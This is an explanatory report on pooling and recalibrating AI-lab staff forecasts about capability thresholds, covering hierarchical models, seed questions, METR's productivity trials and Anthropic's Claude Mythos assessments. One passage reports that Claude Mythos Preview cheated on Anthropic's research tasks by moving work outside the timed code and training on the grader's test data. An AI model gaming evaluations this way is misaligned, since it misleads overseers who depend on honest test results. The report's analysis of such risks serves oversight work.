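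The industry members of these panels forecast AI progress in general, so their employers had little to gain or lose from the answers. None of the panels tested how staff answer when their employer has a stake in the result, which is the situation that matters most for a staff survey. An industry member might agree with outsiders about driverless cars and still understate the chance that their own company's next model has crossed a threshold.

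### A model for staff inside several laboratories

If several companies took part, the analyst could model the differences between them. Suppose staff at three laboratories all answer the same question about the same model. The three-level model for experts in groups then applies, with laboratories as the groups and the adjustment for access added:

zᵢₕ ~ N(μᵢₕ, σ²)

μᵢₕ ~ N(Mₕ + βxᵢₕ, A)

Mₕ ~ N(M, G).

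Mₕ is now the typical opinion at laboratory h among people with little access, and G is the variance between laboratories. Partial exchangeability means that colleagues with the same access are exchangeable, and so are the laboratories. Given M, two colleagues' answers have correlation G/(G + A + σ²), and the correlation is zero for employees of different laboratories.

All three panels have to judge the same model. If each judged its own employer's latest model, their averages would differ because of the models' capabilities as well as the panels' lean, and G would measure both.

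G is hard to estimate from three laboratories because they provide only three values. Suppose the panels are large enough for the analyst to know each Mₕ almost exactly, and the three Mₕ values convert to 5%, 11.4% and 25%. The squared distances of the Mₕ values from their mean add up to 1.70, so the sample variance is 0.85. The chi-squared calculation used for the eight employees, now with two degrees of freedom, gives a 95% interval for G from 1.70/7.38 to 1.70/0.0506, or 0.23 to about 34.

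The upper end of the interval is about 146 times the lower end, a ratio that doesn't depend on the three averages. A laboratory's odds typically differ from the industry's centre by a factor of 1.6 at the lower end and about 330 at the upper end. The interval for the industry's centre is also very wide. With only two degrees of freedom, it extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean, from 1.3% to 57%.

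Only data from more laboratories would narrow these intervals, and few laboratories could be added. Field and colleagues counted five companies at the frontier: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Even if all five took part, the interval for G would span a factor of 23.

A prior on G would rule out the most absurd values. Wilson and colleagues use inverse-gamma priors for the variances within and between groups, and the settings of these priors determine how strongly the decision-maker expects answers within a group to correlate. With three labs, the result would mostly reflect those settings, so the half-t prior that Gelman suggested for small numbers of groups is a better choice for √G.

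The model also cannot detect an error that all the laboratories share. If staff throughout the industry overestimate AI because enthusiasts tend to take these jobs, all of that error goes into M and none into G. Adding a panel of academics as a fourth group wouldn't solve this, because the analyst has good reason to expect academics to differ from company staff and so can't treat the four groups as exchangeable.

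### Stating a range for the bias

A developer that can ask only its own staff can't estimate G. It can state the range of shared lean it considers plausible and show the pooled estimate across that range. The calculation is simple for the eight employees, whose mean log-odds are −2.05.

| Correction to the log-odds | Assumption about the staff | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | They overstate the odds by a factor of 2.7 | 4.5% |
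| −0.5 | They overstate the odds by a factor of 1.6 | 7% |
| 0 | No shared lean | 11% |
| +0.5 | They understate the odds by a factor of 1.6 | 17.5% |
| +1 | They understate the odds by a factor of 2.7 | 26% |

Corrections of up to 1 in log-odds, in either direction, are a reasonable starting point because errors and disagreements of about this size have occurred. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by 1.1 on driverless ride-hailing and by 0.9 on AI-discovered drugs. The experts' forecast of 14% for the programming problems was too low by at least 1.1. However, these forecasts were of shares and scores rather than probabilities that a model had crossed a threshold, and they were among the more striking cases in the surveys.

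The range should cover both directions unless the developer has evidence for one of them. A developer that corrected only for enthusiasm would lower its own risk estimate, and readers could reasonably ask it to justify that. Evidence for a one-sided correction might come from the comparison with outside reviewers, or from past questions on which the staff's answers proved too high.

The table's corrections of −1 and +1 are not the limits of a 95% interval. That would require the shared error to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which, with this panel's spread of answers, implies a correlation of only 0.14 between colleagues' errors. With the starting guess for lab staff, a correlation of 0.5, a 95% interval would need corrections of about 2.5 in each direction, and the pooled estimate would run from 1% to 60%.

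A reader can also ask how large a bias would change the decision. If the developer would add safeguards at 20%, the estimate of 11.4% is too low to trigger them. It would reach 20% if the staff were understating the odds by a factor of 1.9 (0.66 in log-odds). A reader who finds that plausible has a reason to ask for the safeguards now, without settling on a single correction.

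## Calibrating the panel on questions with known answers

Comparing staff with outsiders can show that the two groups disagree, but not which group is right. To measure and correct an error that the whole panel shares, the analyst has to compare the panel's answers with what happened. The correction is useful for estimates about a capability threshold only if the employees make the same kind of error in those estimates.

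### From stated to true log-odds

The usual recalibration model is a straight line:

true log-odds = α + γ × stated log-odds.

A calibrated person has an intercept α of 0 and a slope γ of 1. A positive intercept raises every answer. A slope below 1 means the person's probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. Satopää and colleagues' multiplier works the other way round, because it converts true log-odds into stated ones. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses this line for forecasts from any source.

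Fitting a separate curve to each person works badly when records are short. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), logistic models overfitted the data of many individual forecasters so badly that the researchers switched to a simpler model. The hierarchical alternative is to draw each expert's coefficients from a common distribution:

(αᵢ, γᵢ) ~ N((ᾱ, γ̄), Σ).

Here ᾱ and γ̄ are the panel's average intercept and slope, and Σ contains the variances of the two coefficients and their covariance. An empirical Bayes analyst estimates these from the panel's records, then shrinks each person's coefficients towards the averages.

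Suppose the eight employees forecast whether a new model will complete tasks. Each person gets a different set of 40 tasks, and gives 20 of them a 10% chance of success and the other 20 a 50% chance. The next table shows invented results.

| Employee | Completed, of 20 rated 10% | Completed, of 20 rated 50% | Intercept, slope | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 0.41, 1.18 | 0.34, 0.91 |
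| 2 | 2 | 13 | 0.62, 1.28 | 0.39, 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 0.85, 1.18 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.00, 0.79 | 0.24, 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | −0.20, 0.41 | 0.20, 0.68 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | −0.41, 0.32 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| 7 | 7 | 11 | 0.20, 0.37 | 0.29, 0.65 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 1.10, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.71 |

The model completed 12 of the 20 tasks that employee 1 rated at 50%, a log-odds of 0.41. Since 50% has log-odds of zero, 0.41 is the intercept. The model completed two of the 20 tasks that employee 1 rated at 10%, a log-odds of −2.20. From the 10% tasks to the 50% tasks, the true log-odds rise by 2.60 and the stated log-odds rise by 2.20, so the slope is 1.18.

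The easiest method is to shrink each person's two observed log-odds first and then work out the coefficients. For tasks rated at 10%, the eight log-odds have a mean of −1.39, or 20%, and a sample variance of 0.47. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 1/(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.31. That leaves 0.16 for real differences between people, so shrinkage keeps about a third of each person's distance from the mean. For tasks rated at 50%, the same calculation gives a mean of 58% and keeps about a quarter of the distance. Even with 40 tasks each, most of the apparent differences between employees are noise.

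The panel's average line has an intercept of 0.32 and a slope of 0.78. Applying it raises the pooled estimate from 11.4% to 22%, above the 20% at which the developer in the previous section would add safeguards.

The average correction is also uncertain. A stated 10% corresponds to a true rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 31%. This interval depends on the eight employees having forecast 320 different tasks in total. If they had all forecast the same 40 tasks, their errors would be correlated and the interval would be too narrow. The panel could also make an unusually large error on the threshold question, so the analyst still has to add the shared error variance, κ².

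The analyst can first test whether a correction is needed. *BRcal* (2024) describes an R package that compares a calibrated model with a fitted line, penalising the line for its two extra coefficients. The underlying approximation gives sensible results with as few as 30 forecasts. If the two models start out equally plausible, the odds are about 300 to 1 for miscalibration given all eight records together, but 27 to 1 for calibration given employee 1's record alone.

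### Space debris and fish stocks

A hierarchical model can also correct estimates from people who have no track record. In *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) used data from seven experts who had given 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of radar-tracked objects entering orbit in each of 26 years. Their model gave each expert three multipliers, one for the median and one for the distance from the median to each outer percentile. It assumed that each kind of multiplier came from a distribution shared by all the experts, which they fitted by full hierarchical Bayes.

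One expert's 90% ranges missed the true value in 18 of the 26 years, whereas a calibrated expert would have missed it in two or three. This expert's medians were typically about 2.5 times too high. For a later question, the expert gave percentiles of 572, 712 and 865. Correcting them using only the expert's own record gave 2, 335 and 1,490, while the hierarchical model, which also used the other experts' data, gave 0, 374 and 1,418. The other experts' data made little difference because this expert's answers to 26 questions already provided plenty of information about how to correct the percentiles.

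The hierarchy matters more for a new expert. If a new expert from the same population gave 400, 450 and 500, the model would adjust these to 38, 417 and 1,202, a range almost 12 times as wide. A developer could adjust a new employee's estimates in the same way.

However, the model assumes that experts err independently once their multipliers are known. It treats a year that surprised all seven experts as seven separate pieces of evidence, so the corrections look more certain than they are. Clemen and Lichtendahl also didn't test the corrected ranges on new outcomes.

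Clemen and Lichtendahl discuss an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned that experts who suspect the analyst of adjusting their answers may adjust them first. Employees who learn that their 10% will become 20% might start saying 5%. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong counterargument, though they believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the correction private until everyone has answered.

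A single multiplier or straight line may also be too simple. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, studied six fisheries experts' estimates of the size of 20 fish stocks as a share of their unfished size. The experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones. Perälä and colleagues therefore fitted a flexible curve to each expert's bias, so the correction could vary with the true value.

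They then predicted each stock using only the data from the other 19. Their best model gave the true value, on geometric average, 1.18 times the probability density of a uniform guess. An equal-weight linear pool scored 1.04. A logarithmic pool scored only 0.27, because it combined overconfident distributions into ranges that were far too narrow. Its 90% ranges contained the true value for only 40% of the stocks. None of the six experts did better than the uniform guess on their own. Calibration helped, but occasional very bad answers from otherwise good experts limited the improvement. For most of the stocks, the "true" value was an estimate from a model with much more data.

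### Cooke's classical model

Analysts usually use seed questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method for this. Experts give percentiles for both the seed questions and the questions of interest, and the analyst calculates two scores from the seed questions.

The calibration score measures whether the true values fall in the right parts of an expert's distributions. With 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a calibrated expert should have 5% of true values below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. If pⱼ are these expected shares and sⱼ are the observed ones over n seed questions, the analyst calculates

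2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the p-value, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with one, four, four and one of ten true values in the four ranges scores 0.83. An expert with three, two, two and three scores about 0.002.

The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a uniform or log-uniform one. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and the analyst can set the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The pooled distribution is the weighted linear average of the experts' distributions.

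Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Expertise in a subject therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. They also warn against reading much into small differences between scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten questions and differ in only four medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Ten questions are also too few for the chi-squared approximation to be accurate. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15.

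Some specialists reject the classical model altogether. For a staff panel, its main weakness is that weighting can't correct a shared error. If all eight employees' estimates are too low, every weighted average of them is too low. The method also works mainly with continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but it is rarely used and needs many more seed questions.

### Shrinking the weights

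An expert's weight would change if the analyst asked different seed questions, so it is natural to treat the weight as a noisy measurement and shrink it. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) did this in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, using an empirical Bayes version of the James–Stein rule that shrinks the noisiest weights most. They examined 51 studies.

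Only two of these studies had enough seed questions for a proper cross-validation. Dharmarathne and colleagues calculated weights from the first ten questions in each study and tested the pooled distributions on the rest.

| Study | Weights | Calibration score | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBINTDOS | Classical | 0.750 | 1.04 |
| PBINTDOS | Shrunken | 0.759 | 1.08 |
| RETURNafter | Classical | 0.015 | 0.24 |
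| RETURNafter | Shrunken | 0.004 | 0.28 |

The researchers had expected shrinkage to help, but called the results inconclusive. The improvement in the first study was too small to matter, and calibration worsened in the second. Stein's theorem guarantees a smaller total error in the weights, but not a better pooled forecast. If several experts give similar answers, moving weight from one to another hardly changes the forecast.

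For the other 49 studies, Dharmarathne and colleagues compared classical weights from the full set of seed questions, usually ten, with shrunken weights meant to represent a panel that had answered only seven. The two sets of weights usually performed about equally well, so the researchers concluded that shrinkage could make up for a shortage of seed questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing seven questions from the full set. The shrunken weights therefore used information from all the questions, leaving none for a separate test.

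Broader evidence suggests that averaging matters more than choosing the best people. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often do well for central estimates, while performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. However, the median did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

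A staff panel with short forecasting records should give everyone equal weight and the same recalibration line. Individual corrections become worthwhile once each person has a record of a hundred or more forecasts.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The clearest measurement of a shared error about AI comes from METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the later estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points.

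Outside experts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. Averaging more of their forecasts would have reduced the random error but not the bias they shared.

The developers' forecasts still contained useful information. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least help. In the recalibration model, their intercept was badly wrong but their slope was positive. The ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it was about 1.57 times what the developers had forecast. An analyst who had known this factor could have corrected the average forecast and kept the developers' ranking of tasks.

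That correction may already be out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, AI appeared to cut task time by 18%, with a 95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the experiment was missing people and tasks that AI was especially likely to help. In its later report on the survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) knew of only one study, the original trial, that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.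 An analyst in late 2026 therefore has evidence that this kind of self-report can be badly wrong, but no current estimate of how much to correct it.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with outcomes on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

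| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions all concern the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent surprises. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper in 2024 than it was, and carbon capture from the air to be far more common. An analyst who estimated one intercept from both subjects would mix errors in opposite directions.

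A survey of AI forecasts for 2025 gave more mixed results. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The panel's bias therefore varied by subject, even within one survey about AI.

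These records don't show how well staff at AI developers forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in the 2025 survey as mostly junior, and the organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Becker and colleagues' machine-learning experts included people from frontier labs, but the published results combine them with academics. The tournament results separate superforecasters from domain experts but don't identify lab employees. LEAP, the monthly expert panel described in the previous section, could eventually provide separate scores for industry professionals, but that group would include many people who don't work at a frontier developer.

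### From benchmark scores to rare risks

A benchmark question may have an answer within weeks, and a productivity experiment within months. A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may never have a useful answer, because the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of either 0.01% or 10%. The analyst therefore has to estimate the correction on questions that are answered soon and apply it to questions about catastrophe.

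Hanea and Nane advise choosing seed questions from the same subject and in the same format as the question of interest, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies indicating that experts who were better at describing the uncertainty in single quantities tended to be worse at describing the dependence between quantities. AI forecasters' calibration also varies by type of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that its system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The system's designers therefore added a separate intercept for each source and penalised large intercepts, which shrinks them towards zero.

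In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of several long-term risks. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters would therefore barely change the pooled estimate of those risks. The result doesn't show whether accurate short-term forecasters are also better at judging long-term risks, since nobody knows the right answers.

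Extrapolating the recalibration line shows how fragile a correction can be. If the eight employees put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, the line from their task forecasts changes it to 0.64%, even though none of those forecasts was below 10%. Kahn recalibrates in a different way, by subtracting the expert's usual bias b and then moving the result towards the prior log-odds L₀:

γ(z − b) + (1 − γ)L₀.

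On the seed tasks, where the model succeeded 40% of the time, this can give the same line. But if the analyst then sets L₀ to 0.1% for the catastrophe question, the corrected estimate is 0.15% instead of 0.64%. Both corrections fit the task record equally well, so it can't show which is better.

Incentives are another obstacle, because they may affect staff's answers to the threshold question more than their benchmark forecasts. Putting seed questions on the same form as the threshold question makes the conditions more similar, although staff will still recognise which answer matters to the company. A better record would include past judgements that affected releases and were later checked by outside reviewers.

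### How many questions would be enough

The number of seed questions depends on how common the events are. If each event has a true probability p, the intercept estimated from n independent events has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1−p)), assuming a known slope. Suppose the analyst wants the 95% interval to extend no further than a factor of two in the odds on either side. Then 1.96 standard errors must equal ln 2, or 0.69, and

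n = 8/(p(1−p)).

| True probability of each event | Independent events needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 10% | 89 |
| 1% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | about 8,000 |

These are numbers of events, so having eight employees forecast the same event doesn't reduce how many are needed. Estimating the slope as well would take more events, with a wide range of probabilities.

Collecting the equivalent of fifty independent events could take years, because tasks for the same AI model are not independent. Suppose staff forecast 20 tasks for each new release, and errors on any two of those tasks have a correlation of 0.25. By the formula for the effective number of experts, each release provides as much information as about 3.5 independent tasks. The developer would need 15 releases to reach 50, which would take two and a half years at one release every two months. By then, many of the staff may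 have left and the others may have changed how they forecast. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

The record also needs several types of question, so that the analyst can measure how much the bias changes between them. Suppose staff have long records on benchmarks, task completion, productivity and security incidents, and the four intercepts are 0.3, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.6, with slopes of 1. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.47. If the threshold question is exchangeable with these four types, the 95% interval for its intercept is

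0.4 ± 3.18 × 0.47 × √(1 + 1/4),

or −1.3 to 2.1. The pooled estimate of 11.4% becomes 16%, with a range of about 3.5% to 50%. Thousands more benchmark questions would hardly narrow this range, but several more types of question would.

Some of these types of question should be as close as possible to the risk itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's panellists estimated the chances of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a smaller AI-related harm, and a major government restricting a model's release. The two less extreme events are more likely to give an analyst outcomes to score. A developer could add questions about its own safeguards, such as whether outside testers will get past them within a month.

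Someone independent of the developer should decide the answers. Planned Obsolescence notes that the 2025 survey asked four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework. If the answer is the developer's own risk rating, a forecast by its staff partly measures how well they can predict, or influence, their employer's decision. Forecasts of other respondents' opinions are also no substitute for real outcomes. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error that the institute made in presenting one question about other respondents' opinions and later corrected.

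A developer should record each employee's forecast before the result is known, and note the date, the model, the type of question and whether a release depended on it. With 50 to 100 effectively independent outcomes across several types of question, it could reasonably correct staff forecasts about ordinary capabilities. Correcting their forecasts of a catastrophe with a probability near 0.1% would require thousands of comparable cases, which nobody will have. The developer should publish those forecasts uncorrected, with an uncertainty range at least as wide as the variation between question types implies.

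## Using the pooled prior in a capability or risk assessment

A developer rarely bases a decision on staff estimates alone. It also has test results, usage records and outside reviews. It can use the pooled estimate as a prior and update it with this other evidence, but only if the staff hadn't already used the same evidence in their answers.

### Updating on a test result

The eight employees' pooled estimate of 11.4% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 7.8. Suppose the developer then runs a test that a model would fail 20% of the time if it has crossed the capability threshold and 80% of the time if it hasn't. If the model fails, the odds that it has crossed the threshold fall by a factor of four, because failure is four times as likely below the threshold. The new odds are 1 to 31, or about 3%.

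Now suppose that all eight employees had read the test report before they answered, and had allowed for it correctly. The 11.4% already accounts for the failure, so the analyst should not adjust it further. Without the report, the employees would have said about 34%. Applying the result again would divide the odds for that original estimate by 16 instead of the correct four.

This mistake makes the decision look much safer than it is. For a developer that adds safeguards at 20%, it raises the calculated staff bias needed to change the decision from a factor of 1.9 in the odds to 7.8.

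If only some of the panel knew the result, the analyst should apply only part of the adjustment for it. The centre of the prior is an average of log-odds, so if four of the eight panel members had already lowered their odds by a factor of four, the centre has moved half as far as it should. Applying the other half, which means dividing the odds by two, lowers 11.4% to about 6%.

The width of the prior also affects the prior probability. An analyst needs a single probability for a yes/no event, so if they are unsure of the right log-odds, they should average the probabilities over that uncertainty. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, this average is about 17%, and the failed test lowers it to 5%.

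Some tests provide almost no evidence. If every model above the threshold would pass, but so would 95% of those below it, a pass raises a prior of 11.4% only to 11.9%. Anthropic's automated research tasks had become similarly uninformative by the time it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

### Keeping the prior and the evidence apart

The simplest remedy is to collect the staff's answers before releasing the results. This works for a formal test, but employees also learn about a model by using it every day, so their opinions will overlap with the developer's usage data no matter when they are collected.

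If the staff have already seen a result, the developer can ask what they would have estimated without it. People find it hard to set aside what they know, so it may be easier to ask how much the result changed their estimate. An employee who now says 5%, and who thinks the failed test cut the odds by a factor of four, would have said about 17% before the test. The analyst can undo each person's adjustment, pool the earlier estimates, and then adjust the pooled estimate for the result once. The analyst can also see from the answers whether employees disagree about what the test means.

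A power prior is a cruder remedy. The analyst raises the likelihood from an earlier source of information to a power *a* between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps all of the information and 0 discards it. If the analyst would have started from log-odds L₀ without the panel, and the panel's centre is M, the discounted prior is

L₀ + a(M − L₀).

With a starting point of 50% and *a* at 0.5, the panel's 11.4% becomes 26%, and the failed test then lowers it to 8%. This is still too low if everyone had already allowed for the test. An exponent of about 0.32 would give the correct 11.4%, but to calculate it the analyst would need to know how much the result had changed the staff's estimates. An analyst who knew that could subtract the change directly.

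The discount also weakens everything else the panel knew, including things that no test measured. A power prior is most useful when an overlap clearly exists but nobody can trace it, as with staff opinions and usage data. The developer should then publish the results for several exponents, because the evidence doesn't determine which exponent is right.

### How much the prior weighs, and whether it fits the data

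The prior effective sample size is the number of direct observations that would carry as much information as the prior. Suppose the eight answers had been estimates of the share of week-long tasks that the model can complete. If that share is p and the prior has variance V in log-odds, the effective sample size is roughly

1/(V p(1 − p)).

If the employees' errors are independent, V is 1.59/8, or 0.2, and the panel's average is worth about 50 tasks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, V is 1.79 and the average is worth only five or six.

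Suppose the developer gives the model 20 such tasks and it completes eight. The updated estimate is roughly an average of the prior's 11.4% and the observed 40%, weighted by their sample sizes. It is 20% if the prior counts as 50 tasks, but 34% if it counts as five or six. Readers can judge these sample sizes more easily than a variance. For example, if all eight employees had watched the same few attempts, a prior that counts as 50 tasks would clearly be too strong.

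Before averaging, the analyst should check whether the prior and the data conflict by calculating how often the prior would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Using beta distributions with the same means and sample sizes, the model would complete eight or more of the 20 tasks about 0.6% of the time under the stronger prior and 7% under the weaker one. The 0.6% figure suggests that the staff share an error, the tasks were unusually easy, or something went wrong with the test. In any of these cases, the average of 20% could be a poor estimate.

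Test scores are sometimes misleading. Claude Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tasks. In one, it moved the work outside the part of the program the test timed. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded trials that failed its validation checks, and people reviewed the top scores.

The developer should investigate surprises in both directions. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees believed that Claude Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. It acknowledged that following up on only the positive claims could bias the assessment. Staff may also have overlooked contributions, which this check would not have found.

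### From productivity to the pace of progress

Anthropic used staff estimates to reach a determination in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated their own productivity gain, and their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic combined this with estimates of the elasticity of progress, meaning the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. It concluded that the model sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

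Anthropic didn't give the elasticity, but it estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. If the elasticity ε is constant, then

pace of progress = (productivity gain)^ε.

Setting 2 equal to 40^ε gives an ε of about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The next table shows how the answer changes with each input. The gain of 2.5 is the fourfold gain divided by 1.57, which assumes that staff exaggerate as much as the developers did in their forecasts in METR's first trial. An elasticity of 0.5 is the lowest at which a fourfold gain would double the pace.

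| Elasticity | Productivity gain of 2.5 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The results in this table depend more on the elasticity than on the survey. Surveying more employees would give a more precise estimate of the average gain, but it would not correct an error in the elasticity.

To show how uncertain the result is, the analyst can give each input a distribution. Suppose both inputs are log-normal with independent errors, and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.65 for the productivity gain and a factor of 2 for the elasticity. There is then about a 9% chance that the pace has at least doubled. These widths are only illustrative, but readers who see only "below 2×" can't tell whether that chance is 9% or 0.1%. If the company tends to underestimate both inputs, the errors will compound and the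 chance will be higher.

Anthropic also checked the trend in its models' abilities, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Claude Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.

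This was the most direct evidence that AI hadn't caused the acceleration, but Anthropic said it was the hardest to support publicly because the research was sensitive. It is also more testimony from the company's own staff, so an analyst who treated the survey and the interviews as independent evidence could count the same opinions twice. The earlier trend also can't measure what Claude Mythos Preview itself contributes, since any help with building it came from older models.

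### What later assessments rest on

By August 2026, Anthropic was less confident than before that its models fell short of the threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, one reason was that the company's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

Anthropic also updated the threshold in its August Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a possible early warning. It worries more about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development a thousandfold or far more within a year.

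The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, applies the same two conditions as before: replacement of the research staff or dramatic acceleration. It counts a cost of up to five times the staff's as competitive. Anthropic used four main kinds of evidence to judge that the model met neither condition.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Role of judgement |
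|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Not close to replacing research staff | The company judges its own experience |
| CoBench | Below 85% | Anthropic chose the 85% bar |
| Capability index | 162, with a 95% interval of 158 to 169 | Anthropic chose the benchmarks |
| Internal measures of acceleration | No sustained doubling due to AI | Anthropic redacted many of the measures |

Daily use was again the most important factor in deciding whether the model could replace staff. CoBench provides a more repeatable check. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

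According to Mowshowitz, the August report gave scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. If that is right, these scores are strong evidence against full replacement but weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace, because a model that can't replace all the staff might still make them all faster.

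CoBench results also conflicted slightly with staff opinion. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the result might be a quirk of the test, because the newer model tended to run shorter investigations. The explanation is reasonable, and the gap was too small to affect the decision. But if staff use their own judgement to decide which test results to believe, the tests can't independently check that judgement.

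The capability index is also inconclusive on its own, because its interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 overlaps heavily with the one for Claude Mythos 5, which runs from 156 to 165. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had brought a one-time jump, after which progress continued at roughly its old rate. It acknowledged that its internal measures lag and could miss a very recent acceleration. In its May review, METR had recommended reporting evidence that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

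Outside reviews also overlap with staff judgement. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background information on earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests. Anthropic then cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. METR's findings add its tests and its independent reading of the evidence, but an analyst who treated the two conclusions as separate observations would count much of Anthropic's information twice.

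For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on a questionnaire, an interview, and the model's strong performance on a task that involved training a small language model quickly. In September, METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR later completed a separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, with access to much more internal information.

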